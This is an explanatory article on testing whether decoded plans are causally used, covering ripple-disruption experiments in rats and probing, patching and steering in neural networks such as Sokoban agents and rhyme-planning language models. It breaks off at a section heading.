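# Testing whether decoded plans are used: disrupting replay in animals and altering plan features in neural networks

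## What does it mean to say that a decoded plan is used?

A decoded plan is a future path, action or output that an experimenter can read from internal activity before it happens. Neuroscientists read apparent routes through a maze from a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while the rat is still at the start. Researchers who study artificial neural networks read a game-playing program's coming moves, or the rhyme a language model has yet to write, from the numbers these systems compute on the way to an output. Both groups use a decoder, a statistical model trained to predict some variable from recorded activity. Network researchers usually call it a probe.

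Successfully decoding a plan shows that the information is present, but not that it affects later processing in the brain or network, or that the animal or program would have behaved differently without it. To test that, experimenters have to interrupt the activity, delete it, or replace it with activity from a different plan, and then look for a change in behaviour. The word "used" covers several claims that can be true or false independently, so what such an experiment can establish depends on which claim is meant.

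### Reading a path from the hippocampus

Most of the animal work starts from the place cell, a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in a particular location. Different cells fire in different locations, so a few dozen together cover a maze, and which cells are firing gives a good estimate of where the rat is. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz et al., 2026) reviews this work and its extensions. Some of the cells it describes encode more than location. On the shared stem of a T-shaped maze, "splitter" cells fire differently depending on whether the rat is about to turn left or right.

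While a rat moves, its hippocampal activity rises and falls in the theta rhythm, at about eight cycles a second. As the rat crosses a cell's preferred location, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle. Across many cells, this can produce a theta sequence, in which cells fire in order within a single cycle, starting with those that prefer places just behind the rat and ending with those that prefer places ahead of it. The sequence sometimes covers a route that the rat does not then take.

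A different pattern appears when the rat pauses, rests or sleeps. A sharp-wave ripple (ripple for short) is a burst of fast oscillation lasting roughly 30 to 100 milliseconds. It starts in a part of the hippocampus called CA3, whose neurons excite one another heavily, and inhibitory cells in neighbouring CA1 add the fast component. During many ripples, place cells fire in an order that traces a path much faster than the rat could run it. This ordered firing is called replay. It can run forwards or backwards, and it can trace shortcuts that the animal has never taken. The ripple is an electrical event and replay is the ordered firing that may occur during it, so an experiment that abolishes both does not show which of them mattered.

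To decode a path, experimenters first measure each cell's average firing rate at every location while the rat runs. Call this f_i(x) for cell i at location x. They then take a short window of length τ in which cell i fires n_i spikes, and apply Bayes' rule. On the common assumptions that the cells fire independently and that their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of each location given the spikes is

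P(x | n) ∝ P(x) · ∏ f_i(x)^(n_i) · e^(−τ f_i(x)).

Researchers repeat the calculation over successive windows inside a ripple to get a sequence of positions, then compare it with shuffled data to measure whether it is more path-like than chance would produce. They can check the decoder against the rat's true position while the rat is running, but during a ripple it is usually sitting still, so there is no actual movement to compare with the decoded path. They infer the path from firing order, assuming that a cell stands for the same place during ripples as during running. Network researchers do not have this problem to the same degree.

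### Reading a move or a word from a network

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has one such list at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far. Unlike with a rat's brain, a researcher can record all the activations exactly and rerun the network on the same input as often as needed.

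The simplest probe is linear. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use one of the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token. Each possible answer gets a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b but not the network. Ma and Rui gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and let the models write the second. They then trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, such as "night", from activations at several places in the text, including the line break. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

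Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did the equivalent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. For each square, their probe predicts whether the program will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the correct one is known only once the game is over. The program's memory has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe for one square needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets when they are drawn as arrows on the board.

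A probe could compute the answer itself. If the board determines the solution, a powerful enough classifier will find the solution in any faithful copy of the board, and its success will reveal little about the network. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw board. These did far worse than probes trained on the network's activations, which is good evidence that the network had computed the answer. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes more generally that a probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and probing data as well as on the network.

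### Why decoding shows only presence

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of speaking about a representation: as a state that carries information, as one that is usable, and as one that is used. The retina carries information about which object is in view, but the information is so tangled that extracting it takes most of the visual system. People care about linear probes because they set a higher bar, succeeding only if the information is in a format that a simple later stage could exploit. But a probe's success doesn't show that any later stage does exploit the information, since a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and still be causally inert.

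*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled experiments in which probes reliably recovered a linguistic property from models that could not use that property for their task. Ma and Rui raise the same worry about rhymes. Transformers move information between tokens through attention, in which the computation at one position draws on activations at earlier positions. If the line break draws heavily on the word "fright", activations there will hold information about the rhyme whether or not any later step uses it. According to Pohl, Walker and colleagues in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the same thing can happen in brains when activity spills over from one area into another that has no part in the task. The second area then correlates with both the stimulus and the response.

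A small example makes the gap exact. A cue C is left or right with equal chance. Some internal activity Z matches the cue on 90% of trials. The action A always copies the cue, and nothing on the way to the action takes Z as input. Someone who records Z and A finds

P(A = left | Z = left) = P(C = left | Z = left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The decoder is right nine times out of ten, before the animal has moved. Now let the experimenter force Z to "left" on every trial. The forcing has no effect on the cue, which is still left half the time, and the action still copies the cue:

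P(A = left | do(Z = left)) = P(C = left) = 0.5.

The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ordinary conditional probability, P(A | Z = left), is the frequency of action A among trials on which Z was left. P(A | do(Z = left)) is the frequency of A when someone sets Z to left, overriding whatever normally determines Z while the rest of the system runs as before. If the two probabilities differ, part of the correlation between Z and A comes from something other than Z's effect on A.

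In a second system, the cue fully determines Z, and the action follows Z on 90% of trials and goes the other way on the rest. If nobody has recorded the cue, the two systems produce identical data on Z and A, so no decoder trained on those data could tell them apart. But in this second system, forcing Z to left produces a left turn 90% of the time.

Recording the cue would help. In the original example, the action always matches C on trials where Z and C disagree, so Z predicts nothing once the cue is fixed. Neuroscientists use this logic when they hold the stimulus constant and test whether neural activity still predicts the response. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments with a picture of a rotating cylinder that could be seen as turning in either direction equally well. Activity in MT, a visual area concerned with motion, predicted which direction the animal would report. This is better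 evidence than a bare correlation, but it accounts only for the variables that the experimenters recorded, and an unrecorded common cause could always explain what remains.

A plan can also be used to different degrees, and decoding accuracy is a poor measure of how much it is used. Suppose the action follows Z on a randomly chosen fraction λ of trials and follows the cue on the rest. In the original example, P(A = left | Z = left) becomes 0.9 + 0.1λ, while P(A = left | do(Z = left)) becomes 0.5 + 0.5λ. When λ is 0.2, these probabilities are 0.92 and 0.6. As λ increases from 0 (no use) to 1 (complete use), decoding accuracy rises only from 0.9 to 1, while the probability of going left under the intervention rises from 0.5, which is chance, to 1.

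### Four claims inside one word

"The plan is used" can mean any of the following.

- Necessity: behaviour that depends on the plan fails or changes when the representation is gone.
- Sufficiency: installing a different plan representation produces the behaviour that this other plan specifies.
- Content specificity: the behaviour depends on what the activity represents, and not just on the occurrence of the event that carries it or on the general level of activity.
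- Downstream readout: a later brain area or network component takes the representation as input and uses it to shape behaviour.

Experiments that remove something give evidence about whether it is necessary. In animals, researchers damage or silence tissue, or use closed-loop disruption, in which equipment detects a brain event as it starts and immediately stimulates or silences tissue to cut it short. In networks, they use ablation, which removes a component or feature of the activity by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Pohl and colleagues cite a classic case from vision, in which chemical lesions of MT specifically impaired monkeys' perception of motion.

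Removal experiments can miss a plan that is used, or make something look like a plan when it isn't. If a rat has two copies of a plan in different places, and either is enough to guide a left turn, silencing one changes nothing, even though the brain was using that copy a moment before. Removal can also disrupt the turn by taking away something that is necessary for it but doesn't represent it. For example, cutting off the hippocampus's blood supply would ruin performance in a maze task that depends on the hippocampus, although blood doesn't encode routes.

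Testing sufficiency means introducing activity and seeing whether it produces the expected behaviour. Activation patching replaces activity in one run of a network with activity recorded during a run on a different input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activity to push it towards representing something. With both methods, the experimenter can specify the expected result beforehand. Many interventions would make a Sokoban-playing network fail, but few would make it push a particular box along a particular detour. In animals, the best-known precedent is again in MT, where Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that prefer a certain direction of motion and found that monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

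Doing the same for replay is much harder, because it would require making a chosen set of place cells fire in a chosen order within about a tenth of a second. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, observe that perturbations of the brain are generally low-dimensional. Such perturbations can switch a whole representation on or off more easily than they can edit part of it. Even a successful installation would not settle whether the system normally uses the plan, because a system may respond to a strong artificial signal that it hardly relies on in ordinary operation.

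Testing whether a plan's content is used requires a content-specific intervention, one that changes what is represented but leaves the event carrying it, and activity in general, largely intact. Silencing a ripple fails this test because it removes the replayed path together with the burst of synchronous firing and any strengthening of connections that the burst would have caused. Patching comes closer when the replacement activity comes from a similar input with a different plan, since it then has roughly the same form and strength as the original. Steering and ablation can be more or less specific, depending on how narrowly the chosen direction or component is tied to the plan and on what else shares it.

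Downstream readout needs separate evidence because a change in behaviour does not show how it came about. Silencing, patching and steering can help test this if the experimenter also measures activity in the supposed reader or, in a network, alters only the connection between the plan's representation and that reader. Pohl and colleagues mention a study of this kind in monkeys, in which stimulating the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct gaze, increased the information that neurons in the visual area V4 carried about the stimulus.

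A plan can also be read out without affecting the next action. Baker, Lange and colleagues allow that a state counts as used when it influences another subsystem, such as working memory, even if the animal never acts on what it has stored. Nalluru and colleagues favour the view that replay which goes beyond past experience trains the brain's model of the world, and so improves later behaviour, rather than dictating the immediate choice. If they are right, an experimenter who disrupts replay and looks only at the rat's next turn may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the rat did not use the replay.

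### Published criteria for a representation in use

Scientists disagree about how much of this a claim of representation should include. The survey *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) gave neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers descriptions of brain responses to faces. One of its studies varied whether there was also evidence that a wider network used the response. Citing this work, Pohl and colleagues report that neuroscientists were highly uncertain about which findings count as evidence for a representation.

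Earlier work already included use in the definition of representation. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) start from the view that the nervous system's function is to represent and transform information so as to bring about appropriate decisions and behaviour. Baker, Lansdell and Kording draw a two-part definition from that article, in which states in the brain relate in some way to the things they represent, and the animal uses those states, so that they help determine what it does. This definition is sensible, but it comes without a test. It leaves open how large an effect on behaviour is enough, and what to conclude if another population of neurons would have had the same effect.

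The 2021 preprint by Baker, Lansdell and Kording is stricter and sets four criteria for a representation. The activity must correspond to the thing represented. It must have a causal effect on behaviour. It must be the only activity with that causal role, so that blocking it blocks the behaviour. And it must serve a purpose, because a representation can be wrong only relative to a purpose. The exclusivity criterion is the contentious one, because if two parallel populations can each drive the behaviour alone, neither counts as *the* representation. That would disqualify the rat with two copies of its plan, although both copies may contribute to the turn. The journal version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), is organised around correlation, causal role and purpose. Exclusivity no longer has its own heading, and the causal role has become a "characteristic effect on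 behavior". This formulation is better for work on plans, because brains and large networks have a lot of redundancy, and it would be odd to deny that a working plan is a representation just because it has a backup copy.

Because it is easy to intervene on language models, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding was able to spell out a test for them in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Its three criteria are Information, Use and Misrepresentation. A pattern of activations carries information about a property if a probe can predict the property from the pattern on new inputs. The system uses that information if its output on a given task gets worse when someone reduces the information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. Finally, it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent the property incorrectly.

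The difficulty is in "reduces the information". What matters is the information as the later layers extract it, and nobody knows in advance how they do so. Harding's answer is to let probes stand in for the unknown reader. Take every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for the later layers; plausible might mean linear, and no bigger than it needs to be. An intervention a on the activations h then qualifies if, for every such probe g,

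H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probe's prediction is. In words, every plausible reader must become less certain about the property. Harding concedes that which probes belong in the set is an open problem.

The "otherwise unchanged" condition is hard to meet because the same activations carry many properties. In one of Harding's examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". To choose "waves" over "wave", it plausibly needs both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure that identifies "man" as the subject. An experimenter who tries to erase number but also damages structure will see the model fail and wrongly attribute the failure to number. The demand for content specificity applies here too, and experimenters can at least try to check whether it is met by using further probes.

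The Use criterion depends on finding worse performance, so it can miss cases where a plan is used. Suppose a Sokoban level has two equally good solutions and an experimenter replaces one plan with the other. The program then solves the level by the new route. The plan clearly governed its behaviour, but its score is unchanged. Experimenters therefore have to check which route the program took as well as how well it did.

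*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two other parts of Harding's account. It objects to defining representation relative to a task, arguing that this makes claims about representation much less general. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion because, in its view, representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. The second dispute matters for plans because a decoded path can differ from behaviour without being an error. If a rat replays the left arm and then turns right, its brain may have misrepresented the future, considered an option and rejected it, or remembered an earlier run, and the mismatch would be the same in each case. A criterion that required every plan to match the coming action would rule out deliberation.

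Pohl and colleagues take a looser approach, offering four dimensions along which evidence can accumulate without requiring a minimum score on each. If s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and I(s; r) is the information they share, then sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Invariance means that other variables make no difference to the response once the feature is fixed. Functionality means that later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues say that information measures are not enough to show this, because use is a causal notion.

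In the cue example, Z has a sensitivity to the coming action of about 0.53 but no functionality. The framework also has conditional versions of its measures, which suit decoded plans well because activity that looks like a plan may instead reflect something in the present, such as the rat's position or the cue in front of it. A fair check is whether the activity still predicts the next move when those are held fixed.

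When neurons in MT respond to a moving pattern, the pattern comes first, so the response cannot cause what it represents. A plan that is in use, however, helps cause the action that the experimenter uses to score the decoder. We should therefore expect high decoding accuracy whether the plan drives the action or both have a common source.

### When use amounts to planning

Using a plan is only one part of planning. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, researchers have traditionally used the word "planning" only for programs with an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action would lead to and that the program consults before it acts. Bush and colleagues were studying a program with no such component, so they needed a definition that did not require one. They define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and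 say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions: it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

Each condition calls for different evidence. Probes can show that something plan-like has formed. To test for evaluation, Bush and colleagues look for signs that the program avoids or improves bad plans, for example by switching to a longer route when a shorter one turns out to be impassable. Showing that a plan influences action requires interventions, and the word "used" covers only this third condition. A program that looked up a stored list of moves for each familiar puzzle, held the list in memory and then executed it would be using a plan even in the strictest sense above, but it would not be planning, because it never weighed one list against another.

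Ma and Rui instead call a place in the network a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects the output substantially towards that rhyme. This is a demanding test of sufficiency, but it doesn't test for evaluation. A language model could pass it by choosing the first rhyme that fits, without comparing it with another. That model would not have planned its couplet under the definition that Bush and colleagues use.

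## What happens to learning when a rat's sharp-wave ripples are disrupted?

Ripples become more frequent as rats learn. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, trained rats to collect food from three fixed places and recorded from the hippocampus for two hours after each daily session. After the early sessions, both these rats and rats that had found rewards at random had more ripples during slow-wave sleep. The ripple rate then rose further in the rats learning fixed places, and this second rise was associated with later improvement in the maze.

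Like a decoder's success, this finding is only a correlation. A third factor, such as how alert a rat was during training, could raise both its ripple rate and its later performance. To rule that out, experimenters have to remove the ripples and test whether the rats learn less well.

### How to cut a ripple short

A ripple lasts about a tenth of a second, and nobody can predict when the next one will come. Damaging the hippocampus would remove ripples, but also the place-cell activity that represents the rat's location while it runs. Closed-loop disruption is much narrower because the equipment sends an electrical pulse only when it detects a ripple. The supplement to *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues, 2012) describes one version in enough detail to follow.

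Electrodes in CA1 pick up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the cells around each tip. A filter keeps only frequencies between 100 and 400 Hz, which include the ripple and exclude the much slower theta rhythm. A computer then maintains a running estimate, v, of the strength of the filtered signal. If x_n is the newest sample, the update is

v_n = v_(n−1) + g · (|x_n| − v_(n−1)).

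The gain g is 0.2 when the signal is weaker than the current estimate. When the signal is stronger, a moving average raises g towards 1.2. The estimate therefore rises faster than it falls, which saves a few milliseconds at the start of a ripple.

The computer registers a ripple when the estimate rises four to six standard deviations above the signal's usual level on at least two electrodes. It then sends a single pulse, a fifth of a millisecond long, into the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres connecting the left and right hippocampus. A speed filter blocks the pulse while the rat is running steadily, because fast oscillations at those times are probably not ripples.

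The pulse makes large numbers of cells on both sides fire at once. The whole network then goes quiet, partly because the pulse also drives inhibitory cells and partly because the remaining cells lose their usual excitation. Jadhav and colleagues set the current for each rat at the lowest level that silenced CA1 for about 100 milliseconds. The computer waits at least 250 milliseconds between pulses.

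The pulse stopped ripples within 25 milliseconds of their onset, so the beginning of each ripple survived, and perhaps the first steps of a replayed path did too. The pulse also caused a burst of synchronous firing followed by an artificial silence. If a rat then learns badly, the cause may be the interrupted ripples or these other effects of the pulse.

The delayed-stimulation control separates these two explanations. A second group of rats has the same electrodes, detector and kind of pulse, but the pulse arrives after the ripple has finished, in this case 150 to 200 milliseconds after detection. Both groups lose a similar stretch of hippocampal activity in a similar behavioural state, but only the first group loses its ripples, so a difference in learning between the groups suggests that losing the ripples caused it.

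The control assumes that nothing important happens just after a ripple, which may not be true. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) taught rabbits to blink at a signal, a form of conditioning that depends on the hippocampus, and showed them a bright light between trials. The light left the ripples intact, yet the rabbits learned particularly poorly when it came just after one. A delayed pulse might impair learning in the same way, which would shrink the difference between the groups and make ripples look less important than they are. Adding a third group with no stimulation would show whether the delayed pulses impair learning by themselves.

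### Disruption during rest after training

The first experiments of this kind disrupted ripples only after the rats had finished in the maze. Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, used a maze with eight arms radiating from a centre. The same three arms held chocolate cereal every day. Each rat had three trials a day, and a trial ended when the rat had found all the food or after three minutes. After the day's trials, the rat spent an hour resting or sleeping in a flowerpot at the centre of the maze. During that hour, test rats received a pulse at the onset of each detected ripple, and control rats received one 80 to 120 milliseconds after the onset. Another control group had no implants.

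Girardeau and colleagues followed the rats for 15 days and scored each trial as

p = (2/π) · arcsin √(n/N),

where n is the number of food-bearing arms the rat visited and N is the total number of its visits. A rat that goes straight to the three correct arms scores 1. If it makes two wasted visits on the way, n/N is 3/5 and the score drops to 0.56. Test rats performed worse than controls.

The ripples were intact during the trials, so the pulses cannot have interfered directly with the rat's choices in the maze. They must have affected what the rat carried over from one day to the next. This is usually called consolidation, the process by which a new, fragile memory becomes a lasting one. Girardeau and colleagues found that the overall structure of sleep was the same in both groups, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that an hour of pulses ruined the rats' sleep. Ripples also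 did not rebound after the stimulation ended. At the low intensities used, the pulses did not change the overall firing rate in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010), in *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, compared each rat with itself. The rats learned two identical navigation tasks every day, with an hour's rest after each. In one rest period, stimulation disrupted the activity associated with ripples. The rats learned the task followed by rest without this stimulation significantly faster. A few slow learners could not distort this result, as they can in a comparison between small groups, because any slow learner was slow in both tasks. The stimulation did not change the pattern of sleep and waking in this experiment either.

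These two results are good evidence that activity during ripples at rest contributes to spatial memory, but we can learn little from them about plans in the everyday sense. A rat asleep in a flowerpot is not about to choose a turn, and whatever it replays there can affect its behaviour only hours later, through what it has learned.

### Disruption during the task

Jadhav and colleagues instead cut ripples short while the rats were performing the task and left the rest periods alone. Their maze, the W-track, has three parallel arms joined at one end, with a food well at the tip of each. A rat earns evaporated milk by visiting the wells in the order centre, left, centre, right, centre, and so on. The task combines two rules.

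- The inbound rule applies in either side arm: go back to the centre.
- The outbound rule applies in the centre arm: go to the side arm opposite the one visited last.

To follow the inbound rule, a rat only has to know where it is. To follow the outbound rule, it also has to remember which side it just came from, because the centre arm looks the same either way. Rats with damage to the hippocampus are slow to learn both rules, but they eventually do.

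Six rats had their ripples disrupted, four received delayed stimulation, and four had neither implants nor stimulation. All were new to the track. They ran two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days, with rest periods before, between and after. Each rat in the disruption group received about 1,800 pulses a day and each rat in the delayed-stimulation group about 1,900, or roughly one a second while on the track.

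Jadhav and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates a rat's probability of choosing correctly on each trial, with a 90% confidence interval. They counted a rule as learned from the first trial after which the whole interval stayed above one half, the level expected from guessing.

| Group | Trials to learn the outbound rule | Trials to learn the inbound rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ripples disrupted (6 rats) | 46 to 92 in five rats; the sixth never reached the criterion | 16 to 40 |
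| Delayed stimulation (4 rats) | 11 to 18 | 24 to 39 |
| No stimulation (4 rats) | 18 to 33 | 20 to 34 |

Every disrupted rat learned the outbound rule later than every control rat. There are 3,003 ways to pick six rats out of fourteen, so if the disruption had made no difference, a perfect split in either direction would have a probability of 2/3,003, or just under 0.0007. Every disrupted rat also did worse than every control rat on outbound trips over the last two days. The groups were indistinguishable on inbound trips. The delayed pulses seem to have done no harm, because the rats that received them did as well as the unstimulated ones.

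The normal inbound learning rules out many other explanations for the outbound deficit. A rat that was in discomfort, confused about its location or uninterested in milk should have struggled with both rules. The outbound rule is probably harder to follow consistently, since the control rats whose later performance is described below chose correctly on 80% of outbound trips and 96% of inbound ones. A mild general impairment could therefore show up there first. But the delayed pulses would have caused most kinds of general impairment too, and the rats that received them learned the outbound rule quickly.

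A pulse during a ripple might still permanently alter the hippocampus in a way that a delayed pulse would not, since many neuroscientists suspect that connections between neurons change easily during ripples. The earlier sleep experiments had not controlled for this. Jadhav and colleagues therefore sent occasional test pulses during the rest periods and measured how strongly CA1 responded. They found no change from before the track sessions to after them.

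Place cells were also normal. For each cell, Jadhav and colleagues correlated its pattern of firing along the track in the day's first session with its pattern in the second. The average correlation was 0.80 across 108 cells in disrupted rats and 0.81 across 96 cells in rats with delayed stimulation. During later rest, cells with neighbouring preferred locations still fired together in ripples, equally strongly in both groups. So the disrupted rats still had a stable map of the track and an apparently normal replay-like process at rest, but they had lost the activity during ripples on the track.

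### Learning a rule or applying it

A rat has to learn the outbound rule and also apply it on every trip, so the deficit could come from a problem with either. By the end, most of the disrupted rats chose better than chance but still did worse than the controls, which suggests they had trouble applying the rule as well as learning it.

Jadhav and colleagues tested this more directly in a small additional experiment. After the eight days, they took three rats from the delayed-stimulation group and timed the pulses to disrupt their ripples for two more days. The rats' outbound choices had been correct on 262 of 327 trips (80%) over the previous two days. With ripples disrupted, this fell to 229 of 317 (72%), and all three rats got worse. Inbound choices stayed 96% correct. Since the rats had already learned the rule, slow learning cannot easily explain the drop.

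The evidence here is weaker than for the main result. The drop is eight percentage points in three animals. The reported p-value of 0.02 was calculated as if all the trips were independent, although trips by the same rat on the same day are likely to be similar. The rats also remained well above chance, so they must have had some way of choosing the correct arm without complete ripples.

Even if the drop is real, it fits more than one account of what ripples do. A rat about to leave the centre arm has to remember which side arm it last visited and then head for the other one. Disrupting its ripples might impair that memory or the plan for where to go next. Jadhav and colleagues propose that replay supplies both, with ripples carrying information about past locations and possible future paths to areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which use it first to learn the rule and then to apply it.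 They did not record from the prefrontal cortex in this experiment, so they could not test whether it uses the information this way.

Their explanation for the intact inbound learning is that ripples might matter only when the relevant experience lies further back, and that other brain areas keep track of the immediate past. To learn the inbound rule, a rat has to connect a reward with the arm it has just left, while for the outbound rule it has to connect the reward with the arm it visited one trip earlier. This is reasonable, but the two rules differ in several ways, and the experiment did not vary the age of the memory separately.

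Awake ripples also seem to help rats settle on a new route. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* describes an experiment in which the reward moved and rats had to find an efficient path to its new position. Rats whose ripples were disrupted kept changing their path between trials, even after they had first taken the best one. Stimulation delayed by 250 milliseconds did not have this effect, nor did disrupting ripples in rats that had nothing new to learn. However, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found no such benefit of ripples when rats had to memorise rewarded places.

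### Making ripples longer

If disrupting ripples harms outbound performance, extending them might improve it. Rats have more long ripples, those above 100 milliseconds, in unfamiliar mazes and demanding memory tasks. On a maze with the same rules as the W-track, long ripples were also more common before correct choices than before mistakes.

Experimenters have extended ripples with optogenetics. They used a virus to give CA1 neurons a light-sensitive protein and implanted optical fibres above them. When the detector registered a ripple, a 100-millisecond light stimulus kept the neurons firing and roughly doubled the ripple's length. In control sessions the light came 400 to 1,000 milliseconds later and produced a separate, artificial ripple. The rats had to wait 20 seconds in the centre arm before each outbound trip, and most of their ripples occurred during that wait.

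Extending the ripples increased the proportion of correct outbound choices, compared with both the delayed light and no light. The rats also reached 80% correct in fewer sessions. Their inbound choices did not change. The experimenters later used brief, intense flashes to cut ripples short in five of the rats. Outbound performance fell, while inbound performance again stayed the same.

The improvement strengthens the case considerably. Many kinds of interference with the brain make an animal worse at a task, but few make it better at exactly the part that the opposite manipulation impairs, and it is hard to see how a nonspecific side effect of stimulation could do so. The delayed-light control added ripple-like activity without helping the rats, so extra firing in CA1 helped only when it continued a ripple that the brain had already started.

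Recordings suggest why. The light brought in neurons that usually fire less, many of them place cells for the side arms of the maze, rather than simply making the same neurons fire again. Cells for the same side arm tended to fire together across the natural and extended parts of a ripple, as if the light had let a sequence already under way continue. The separate artificial ripples contained much less information about place.

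Lengthening ripples comes closer to testing sufficiency than disrupting them does, but the experimenters could not make a ripple replay a path to the left arm instead of the right. They shone the same light over the same tissue every time, and the state of the network at that moment determined which cells were active in the ripple.

### Disruption and rapid learning of new associations

Rats that already know how a task works can learn new facts within it very quickly. Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, asked whether ripples during rest contribute to this fast learning. They first taught rats to match six flavours with six arms of a maze. For example, a rat that tasted coffee at the start of a trial could find a larger coffee-flavoured pellet at the end of one particular arm. Training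 took 30 days spread over six to eight weeks.

Bhattarai and Dragoi then replaced three or all six of the flavours with new ones. The rats met each new flavour three times in the first session and found the matching arms at about chance level. After about an hour of rest or sleep, they usually got more than 70% right. On average, they learned the new pairs in 1.08 sessions, compared with 16.25 for the original ones.

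Bhattarai and Dragoi trained four more rats for the disruption experiment and disrupted ripples in two of them. Each of these two rats had three disruption days and two days with stimulation delayed by 200 milliseconds. On a disruption day, a rat had three sessions with the new flavours, and its ripples were cut short in the two rest periods between them. The rats did not learn the new pairs in any of the three sessions. They improved somewhat during the second session but lost the gain over the rest that followed. They still did well on pairs that had not changed. With delayed stimulation, the same rats learned the new pairs after one session.

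After a night's sleep without stimulation, the disrupted rats performed well on both old and new pairs. Bhattarai and Dragoi conclude that disruption blocked rapid, insight-like learning but spared a slower kind. Alternatively, there may be only one kind of learning, which was delayed until the rats had a rest period with intact ripples.

The data come from only two rats, yet the statistics treat each experiment, or each round of trials within a session, as a separate observation. The conditions were also not perfectly matched, since one of each rat's three disruption days involved six new flavours and the control days involved only three. That probably matters little, because undisturbed rats learned six new pairs as fast as three. A bigger concern is that the pulse briefly increased firing in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area important for this sort of learning. The delayed pulse controls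 for this only if it excites the prefrontal cortex in the same way. The result fits well with the earlier rest experiments, but it needs repeating in more animals.

### One pulse for every ripple

Independent laboratories have found that disrupting ripples impairs learning, in different mazes and at different times relative to training. Together with the benefit of longer ripples, these findings are strong evidence that hippocampal activity during ripples matters for some kinds of learning, but much weaker evidence that a rat uses the particular path an experimenter can decode from a ripple.

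This is because the detector responds to the strength of a fast oscillation, regardless of which place cells are firing. It triggers the same pulse whether the cells trace the left arm, the right arm or no recognisable path. On the W-track, it triggered a pulse about once a second.

Cutting ripples short would make a rat worse at outbound trips, but not inbound ones, in either of two cases. In the first, the rat uses a replayed path as a plan. After waiting in the centre arm, it turns into whichever side arm its hippocampus replayed last. In the second, the rat doesn't use a replayed path as a plan, but any ripple helps other brain areas retain the memory of the previous trip, whatever order the place cells fire in.

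In the notation of the earlier cue example, let R be whether a ripple is complete or interrupted, and let Z be the path it contains. The disruption experiments compare behaviour under do(R = interrupted) with behaviour when the ripple is complete. They don't set Z, so they can't distinguish the two rats. That would require comparing the probability of a left turn under do(Z = left) and under do(Z = right), with a complete ripple both times. Only the first rat would turn different ways in the two cases.

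Bhattarai and Dragoi came closest to linking what they decoded with what they disrupted. In the undisturbed rats, they decoded hippocampal activity around ripples during the rest after the first session with new flavours. This activity resembled that of the successful session that followed more than that of the session before the flavours changed. They found no such bias on control days, when there was nothing new to learn. They take this as evidence that the hippocampus reorganises itself during rest in a way that guides the later learning. But they disrupted ripples in different rats, and they leave to future work how disruption changes the activity pattern.

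## Does replay guide the rat's next choice?

Cutting a ripple short could affect a rat's behaviour seconds or days later. Deceuninck and Kloosterman distinguish three time scales on which replay in a waking rat might matter.

- The coming choice: a replayed path helps the rat decide where to go in the next few seconds.
- Memory over minutes: replay keeps a recent event available until the rat needs it, such as which arms it has already emptied.
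- Learning over hours and days: replay has little effect on the current trial, but many replays together build up lasting memories, as ripples during sleep seem to do.

A replayed path would be a plan for what the rat does next only on the first time scale. The main W-track experiment cannot separate the three time scales, because the rats were still learning the task while Jadhav and colleagues disrupted their ripples.

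The evidence is strongest for the longest time scale. For the rat's next choice, recordings of what rats replay give conflicting results, and the clearest effect of an intervention comes from an experiment that silenced much more than replay.

### What rats replay before they choose

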